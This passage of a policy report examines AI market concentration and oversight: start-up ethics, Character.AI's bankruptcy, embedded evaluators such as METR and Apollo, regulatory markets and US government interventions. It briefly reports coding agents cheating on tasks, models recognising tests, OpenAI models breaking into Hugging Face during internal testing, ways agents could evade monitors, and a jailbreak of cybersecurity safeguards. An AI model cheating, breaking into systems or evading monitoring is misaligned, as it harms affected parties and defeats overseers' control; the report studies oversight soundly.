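If the incumbent's data is finite, the amount an entrant needs depends on how much the incumbent has. When the incumbent has little data, the entrant needs about the same amount, because the shortage hurts the incumbent more than its safety labels do. In a middle range, the entrant's requirement grows with the incumbent's data to the power of 0.75, so multiplying the incumbent's data by 16 multiplies the entrant's requirement by only 8. Beyond that range, extra data barely helps the incumbent keep the entrant out.

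The entrant can also face a safety limit. If its limit is looser than the incumbent's, it still needs only finite data, but its advantage shrinks quickly as the two limits converge. Each limit reduces performance, and halving the gap between the two losses multiplies the data requirement by about 8 at first, and by about 15 once the gap is smaller.

Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny of dominant companies can make a market more competitive but less safe. Entrants win customers partly by committing safety violations that the incumbent can't risk, which leads to what the researchers call "a race to the bottom for safety". A regulator who exempts small companies to encourage competition may therefore also reduce safety.

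The result depends on the strong assumptions that every user picks the product that performs best and that companies differ only in their data. Real entrants also need computing power and have to spread the fixed costs of safety work over fewer customers, which reduces their advantage. The model covers only entry, and a new company might attract scrutiny and lose its advantage as soon as it succeeds.

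The most important assumption is that safety and performance conflict. If the useful and safe answers were the same, L would be zero and looser limits would not help the entrant. This is nearly true for some failures, such as a coding agent cheating on its task, which makes it both less safe and less useful. The conflict is stronger when a model refuses dangerous requests, because it will also refuse some harmless ones that a less cautious competitor can answer.

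### Ethics practice inside start-ups

Most AI start-ups do not train frontier models, and the main studies of how they handle ethics predate ChatGPT. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) surveyed 225 AI start-ups and found that 58% had written AI principles. Start-ups were more likely to have principles if they shared data with large technology firms, had dealt with privacy regulation or had raised money from institutional investors beyond the earliest stage.

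A company can write principles without acting on them, so Bessen and colleagues also asked whether start-ups had given something up, such as by dropping training data or turning down business. Start-ups that shared data with large technology firms and had experience of the EU's data protection law were more likely to have done so. This suggests that large partners and regulators can improve a small company's behavior, although the companies reported their own behavior and the more careful ones may simply attract such partners.

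Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI start-ups for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Many cared about scientific rigour, but the investors and customers they depended on either couldn't judge it or were more interested in the business. The entrepreneurs therefore marketed their products with hype they did not believe, while trying to keep their standards internally. Vakkuri and colleagues found in an earlier case study, *"This is Just a Prototype"* (2020), that developers in start-up-like projects largely ignored ethics. A common excuse, quoted in the title, is that the product is only a prototype, which is harder to accept once it has real users.

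These studies mostly covered fairness, privacy and honest claims, and the companies in them could not yet build on today's general-purpose models. The more recent evidence is journalism. For *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) spoke to start-up founders that September, during a week of public alarm about AI safety. The founders were mainly thinking about cybersecurity, which makes sense for companies that run other developers' models and hold customers' data. This focus leaves the more severe risks to the companies that train the models.

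AI is making some checks affordable for small companies. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the assistant start-up Town, told Dotan and colleagues that continuous security monitoring used to cost too much to be worthwhile, but now it is worth it. Erik Bernhardsson of Modal, an AI infrastructure company, said it used models to partly replace expensive outside security consultants. Modal may find more flaws this way, but its reviews become less independent, because an outside consultant can tell a customer or an investor something the company would rather not admit.

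A small company has some advantages in overseeing itself. Employees can reach the founder quickly, whereas a report at a large lab might pass through three committees. The founders may have started the company because they cared about safety, as Anthropic's did, and they can hire a team of 20 almost entirely from people who agree with them. But such a team may be less likely to notice a mistake that all its members share.

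Many start-ups also need less oversight. A company that uses someone else's model to summarise meetings could leak a customer's secrets, but it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the model's developer has already done some of the testing. Requiring the same checks of it as of OpenAI would waste money. But a small staff doesn't reliably mean a company can do little harm, because a few dozen people can serve millions of users or release model weights that nobody can take back.

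### How start-ups end

In *Startup Failure* (2023), Pollman describes how investors and founders often avoid an open collapse by selling a struggling company or finding its team a new employer. The table shows how each of these exits usually affects oversight, though a contract or court can change the outcome.

| How the company ends | Staff | Safety policies | Records and user data |
|---|---|---|---|
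| A larger company buys it | Most join the buyer, which can keep or disband the safety team | The buyer's policies replace them | Go to the buyer |
| A larger company hires its leaders | Founders and selected researchers leave, and the others stay | Remain in place, with fewer people to apply them | Usually stay behind |
| It closes or goes bankrupt | Lose their jobs unless a buyer rehires them | Lapse unless a buyer or court keeps them | A buyer takes them, or the company deletes them |

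When a larger company buys a start-up, oversight can improve because the start-up's product may get a proper security team and legal department for the first time. The purchase can also remove a company whose standards were stricter than the buyer's.

When one company hires most of another's staff, safety promises can stay with a company that can no longer keep them. In May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left for Microsoft, Inflection AI joined the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but it was not on METR's list of companies that had done so at the end of 2025. By then Inflection had stopped competing to build the most advanced models, so the missing framework mattered less than the staff's move to Microsoft. The people who had built Inflection's models were working under Microsoft's rules, and Inflection's promise did not bind Microsoft.

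Competition authorities have started to examine these deals. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, although it found no harm to competition. Dotan and colleagues report that by September 2026 the US Justice Department was looking at Nvidia's group hire from the chip start-up Groq. But merger reviews are about prices and rivals, and neither authority has a duty to ask whether a safety team will survive or who will be responsible for a product whose designers have left.

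### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2024, Google rehired the company's founders, who had left Google three years earlier, and paid to license Character.AI's technology. After the deal, the start-up had 70 employees, 20 million monthly users and a projected $50 million in annualized revenue, according to AiNews' *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*. That is about 286,000 users per employee.

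In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the service, and more families later sued too. In October 2025, 20 months after Setzer's death, the company announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) links the decision to the lawsuits and to pressure from regulators, so external oversight did eventually change the product.

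Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the two founders and Google's parent, Alphabet, were also among the defendants likely to settle. The group hire had not prevented them from being sued. It may have helped the families, because Google can pay a large settlement and a start-up with 70 employees may not be able to.

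Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued the company the day after the settlement, in the first chatbot harm case brought by an American state. *Character.AI Lawsuits for Child and Teen Harm*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Gibbs Mura, describes another suit that the firm filed on August 13.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of the company's peak valuation. The sale still needed the court's approval.

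Bankruptcy weakens liability as a check. American law normally pauses private lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and people with unsettled claims have to share what is left with its other creditors. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its laws, but it can't easily collect money. A court can also let a buyer take over the business free of most old claims, so the product may continue under a new owner that owes nothing for the harm the product did before the sale.

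The assets for sale included users' conversations, and 42 attorneys general objected to selling them, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). When Character.AI announced the auction result in December, it said that the service would keep running and that user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Withholding minors' chats from the buyer protects their privacy, but the chats are also evidence of what the product did to them. Investigators may lose the best record of the harm unless a court orders someone to preserve the chats.

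## Outside evaluators with few large clients

Courts examined Character.AI's conduct only after a user had died. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its safety practices, try to find problems earlier. They have very few frontier AI companies to work with. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has piloted risk assessments with just five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

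### How an evaluation works

The developer usually chooses the evaluator, and the two agree on what to test. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and hack. The outside teams used their own methods.

Some evaluators charge the developers they evaluate, while others refuse their money. METR is funded mostly by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers.

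Next, the developer grants access. Until recently this usually meant access to a nearly finished model shortly before release, and the access can be brief. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's reasoning on two of them, according to its *Scheming research* page.

Testing only the final version of a model misses important risks, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. Some of the worst risks arise while staff are using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face long before there was a final version, so testing that version could not have prevented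 the break-in.

The evaluator then writes a draft, and the developer checks it for confidential information before publication. The developer mostly decides what happens after a bad finding, at least until Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and wrote that the report did not "adequately support" its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic published another risk report in August, and METR disagreed with part of that one too.

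OpenAI responded more concretely to a test of its internal monitoring. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for ways an AI agent could avoid the monitors. They found several, and also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

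### The embedded evaluators of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. Sam Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving this access to METR. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

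On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is studying what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight.

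The table sets out three of the agreements, using the terms that the companies and evaluators have published.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
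| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto for Anthropic | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
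| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it mattered | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether redactions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

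The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits, because the 2026 break-ins happened during internal tests. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will not learn what it finds. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full, unredacted findings, which is useful because the committee can halt a release and has no internal audit team to inform it. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

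The pilot falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, but he is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let credible evaluators in. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential to the deal. Such explanations at least let readers discount conclusions that rest on poor access.

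### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR has already published one assessment, based on unusually deep access to Anthropic, of how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

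Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

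An outsider with only public data could have attempted the benchmark analysis but could not have compared Anthropic's public and private accounts. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR also read a confidential version, in which Anthropic was less certain that the speed-up was below two. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

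The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but its earlier warning to investors suggests that the review was not the only reason.

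Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

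Anthropic's reason is plausible. If a lab has found a way to do research twice as fast, publishing the details would help its rivals do the same and make the race harder to slow down. But a company could use the same reason to hide evidence that its evaluator had misjudged the risk. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making anything public, but nobody has announced such an arrangement.

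The access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR said when evidence was informal. For example, staff estimated in Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, and METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### What evaluators risk by upsetting a client

METR has been open about how its need for access affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR examine their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR contested redactions only when it thought they mattered a great deal. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and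 it avoided obvious comparisons between the companies. METR explains that its work depends on "strong working relationships" with them.

The main problem for an evaluator is that a lab can take away its access. Money matters less, since METR refuses the labs' money and had no trouble raising it elsewhere. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. If one client leaves, an evaluator with five equal clients loses 20% of its work, while an accounting firm with 500 loses 0.2%. The evaluator also can't replace the lost access by working with another company, because only Anthropic, for example, has the records of how it trained Claude.

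Donors don't always solve even an evaluator's funding problems. Apollo Research (2024) was already working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising and still seeking long-term philanthropic commitments of at least $1 million a year.

Accenture, by contrast, can afford to lose Anthropic's fees. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their evaluation partnership, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture as fees, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms. When it announced the partnership, Anthropic said that pooled or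 government funding would be better and that neither exists yet.

Personal ties between evaluators and labs also matter. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with lab staff. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest. Stricter rules would make qualified evaluators harder to find, though, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them have worked at a lab or have friends there.

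Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, and they report to an agency that can fine it or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish its findings or leave.

### Choosing the kindest evaluator

A developer can also pick the evaluator whose answer it likes best, which biases the results even if every evaluator is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp showed this for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). Suppose evaluators' scores for a developer are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. If the developer gets two private assessments and publishes only the better one, the published score is too high by 0.56σ on average. With three assessments it is too high by 0.85σ, and with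 five by 1.16σ.

The bias grows with σ, so it is largest where experts disagree most. METR's range for a single company's speed-up was 1.1 to 2.9, even though one team produced it from one set of data. This suggests σ is large for questions about frontier AI. There is no evidence that any lab has commissioned several assessments and withheld the unfavorable ones, but outsiders would not have known if this had happened in the pilot that let participants leave without disclosing it.

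Common standards can make it harder for companies to overstate how thorough an evaluation was. Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for frontier AI audits. The lowest is a time-limited audit with some non-public information, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. They want every frontier developer to meet the first level and the most advanced ones to reach the second soon. If companies had to state the level of each audit, they could not present a three-day test as the equal of a six-month investigation.

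### Why few clients can also help

An evaluator with few companies to study can get to know them well. METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research twice in 2026, so it could compare the second set of arguments with the first. It has also tested the internal monitoring at two labs, first at Anthropic for three weeks in March and later at OpenAI. Anything it learned about evading one system could help it test the other. An evaluator that had to cover hundreds of companies would probably rely on questionnaires instead.

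The labs depend on the evaluators too. Few organisations could convince a sceptical expert by giving their approval, so a lab that drove METR out would struggle to find an equally credible replacement. That gives METR some bargaining power, provided it can say publicly why it left. Developers could also remove an evaluator by buying it. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

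Outside evaluators that examine a few companies closely examine the rest less. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 contains seven reviews or tests of Anthropic, three of OpenAI and none devoted to any other developer. Anthropic has given METR access more often than its rivals have, so METR has learned more about Anthropic and is better able to find the next problem there. A company that refuses access faces fewer informed criticisms, which may be one reason why the most open labs sometimes look worse in the news than the secretive ones.

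### Who evaluates small developers

Smaller developers get much less outside scrutiny before release. In the AI Safety Index, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for risk assessment, the domain that includes outside testing. Thinking Machines is an exception, since it gave four outside organisations early access to its first models.

Cost is part of the reason. Employing six specialists for four months at $400,000 a year each would cost about $0.8 million, which is 0.004% of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 1.6% for one earning $50 million. A donor-funded evaluator could do the work for free, but it will usually choose the most capable models, because discoveries about them matter most.

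Open weights help here because, once they are released, anyone can test the model without the developer's permission. Gray Swan's public tracker, for example, includes models from Z.ai and Moonshot. But such tests come too late to change the release and show nothing about how the company used the model internally.

Application start-ups mostly face a different kind of outside check. Their business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the start-up's security controls. The start-up chooses and pays the auditor. The report covers how the company protects data, not whether its AI product gives dangerous advice.

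### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose turning outside evaluators into regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved those outcomes. Every AI company would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete for clients. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate AI.

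Supporters of licensed private regulators argue that these regulators could pay for technical talent that governments struggle to hire, and would have a reason to invent cheaper and better tests. Each company would be required to have a regulator but could switch to a different one. To stop regulators from competing by being lenient, the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that fall short.

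Hadfield and Clark warn that a market of private regulators needs enough companies to regulate, and that two or three cannot sustain it. The five best-equipped frontier developers are not many more. If three regulators shared them, two would have two clients each and the third would have one. A regulator that lost a client would lose half or all of its business, and the government would hesitate to withdraw a regulator's licence if the other two could not take on its clients. Such a market suits the thousands of companies that build AI applications better than it suits frontier labs.

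How the government pays these regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market using evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. In this model, rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a "bounty incentive", tends to fail. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", which reward regulators by default and withhold the reward when the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

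Suppose, for example, that careful checking costs a regulator $2 million a year and the reward is $5 million. Companies learn which regulators are careful and behave safely only under those. With a bounty, the careful regulator loses $2 million because it never catches anyone, while the careless one breaks even. With a vigilant incentive, the careful regulator always collects its reward and makes $3 million. If the government discovers 60% of the failures that careless regulators miss, a careless one makes 40% of $5 million, or $2 million, which is less than the careful one makes.

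In this example, the government has to discover at least 40% of missed failures, which is the cost of care divided by the reward. That may be feasible for frequent problems such as privacy violations, but it is much harder for rare catastrophic risks, where a careless regulator could collect rewards for years before anything went wrong. A larger reward lowers the required share, but the government would still need some way to look for failures itself.

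### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to have regular pollution audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the centrally paid auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

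Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest polluters cutting the most. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central payment.

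Competition between inspectors can weaken oversight. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages appeared to use leniency to win business. The study is observational, so drivers in areas with many garages might have had cleaner cars, although the researchers adjusted for differences between vehicles. New York also capped the price of a test, which gave garages fewer honest ways to compete.

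Credit rating agencies are closer to AI evaluators because they judge complicated risks for large companies that pay them. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's growth from about a tenth of the American market to about a third, which challenged Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In industries where Fitch gained more share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Agencies may have less reason to protect their reputations when they have to share the market, because a good reputation then brings in less future profit.

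That result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) argue in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that Fitch had a larger share in industries that differed in other ways, and they found no effect of competition after accounting for those differences. The evidence that competition corrupts ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence from Gujarat that letting firms choose and pay their own auditors corrupts audits.

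### What would work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. A levy of 0.1% on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $105 million a year. That is more than METR raised in its six-month drive, and no evaluator would depend on a particular lab for its income. But the labs would still control evaluators' access, which METR worries about losing.

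Randomly assigning evaluators to developers is harder when there are so few of both. It would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it would also break up the long relationships that let METR compare one Anthropic report with the next. A compromise would be to keep a permanent evaluation team at each lab and randomly assign a second team to check part of the first team's work.

Gujarat's repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy. A technician there could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Evaluators can repeat some AI tests this way, such as counting how often a model cheats on a fixed set of tasks. They cannot yet do this for broader judgements, such as whether a company's research has become dangerously fast, because those have no agreed instrument or legal limit.

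All three reforms also need someone who can compel the developer to take part. Anthropic could pay into a common fund one year and stop the next. The state required the plants in Gujarat to have an audit, so they could not opt out.

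## Which companies governments can watch and which the law covers

A government can force a developer to accept an audit, as Gujarat did with its factories, but only if officials know the developer exists, have the staff to check it and have a law that covers it. Concentration makes it easier to identify developers and to have enough staff to check them. Whether the law covers a developer depends on where legislators set their thresholds, and American states have mostly chosen to exempt small companies.

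### Why a few developers are easier to watch

Training a frontier model has usually taken a huge number of chips in a few data centres, which are hard to hide. As Caputo (2025) explains, regulators can track which companies are buying that much computing power and predict roughly how capable their next models will be. They can then focus their evaluations on a few large companies, which can best bear the burden of being evaluated.

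Suppose a regulator has 60 examiners. It could place six at each of ten firms or one at each of 60. Six examiners can divide the work of testing models, reading training records and following how the company decides on releases. One examiner at a company with thousands of staff will mostly read what the company sends. As a compromise, the regulator could place six examiners at each of the five best-equipped developers and one at each of 30 others.

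Real agencies are not much larger than this. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff that year, many of them doing research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is probably smaller. Congress gave its predecessor $10 million for 2024, enough for 40 people at $250,000 each including overheads. The AI Office can demand information by law, while the British and American bodies depend on developers' consent for access.

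The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and spies on foreign communications, has far more people. Tens of thousands work at its headquarters site, though that total covers every kind of work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models for dangerous abilities. The NSA is also the least open of the four about what it finds.

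Large developers can pay for their own supervision. New York and Illinois will each charge them a share of the cost of administering its AI law. If ten developers equally split the cost of a 60-person office, at $250,000 a person per year, each would pay $1.5 million a year. That is less than 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion. These companies can't legally stop paying if they dislike a finding, as a lab could with an outside evaluator it pays by choice.

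Caputo also warns that the advantage may not last. It depends on pretraining, the first and traditionally largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of their progress from later training and from running models for longer before they answer, so regulators can learn less from the size of a pretraining run than they used to.

### What the convenience costs

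If most people use a few companies' models, one missed flaw can affect most users. Suppose a developer's checks have a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If that developer serves everyone, the flaw has a 10% chance of reaching every user. If ten developers each serve a tenth of users, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that flaws reach more than half of all users is about 1 in 6,800.

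But the chance that at least one of the ten developers misses a flaw is 65%, so which market is safer depends on the type of harm. A hidden instruction that makes AI agents leak data does damage roughly in proportion to how many people use the agents, so concentration makes the worst case worse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model with weak safeguards, so ten developers give them more chances. The calculation also makes the ten-developer market look safer than it is, because developers copy one another's methods and probably miss some of the same flaws.

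The other drawback is dependence. If a government relies on a company's models for defence or for finding software flaws, stopping that company also hurts the government, so officials may hesitate, as they might before closing a country's largest bank. Two events in 2026 give some evidence about whether officials do hesitate.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", a notice to a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models.

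Anthropic responded by disabling Fable and Mythos for all customers late that Friday, presumably because it had no quick way to check every customer's nationality (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

The government was concerned about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit what a model will do. Here the safeguards restricted some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

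The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records. They had lasted 18 days. According to Mayer Brown, the department had already authorised release to specific trusted partners.

The government was clearly willing to suspend a leading lab's models, at least for a few weeks. One letter to Anthropic cut off all users of two models within hours, which would have been impossible if the company had published the weights. But the exception for trusted partners suggests that officials did not want to do without the models entirely. Outsiders can't judge whether the suspension was justified, because they have seen neither the order nor the evidence behind it.

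This does not seem to have been an isolated case. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". A regulator can do this in private when it deals with only a few companies, but it would have to write its criteria down if it supervised hundreds.

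### The NSA's reported request

In December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

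VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the labs to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

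The labs responded on December 5. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

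Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Public accounts differ on whether the agency asked for a pause, and it is unclear from them whether any lab agreed to one.

Concentration probably helped. With only three companies involved, officials could discuss the problem in private for months and prepare advice on moving to safer encryption. VandeHei calls this "smart, proactive thinking". But the government learned about the weaknesses because the labs chose to report them. It might not have noticed a lab that kept quiet, and even a full pause by American labs would not have bound anyone abroad.

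The request was also weaker than the June order, because a lab can turn down a request, whereas Anthropic needed a licence to keep serving foreign users of Fable 5. A government that needs a company to keep volunteering its discoveries has a reason to ask rather than order, so this case fits the worry about dependence better than the first one.

### What the statutes require

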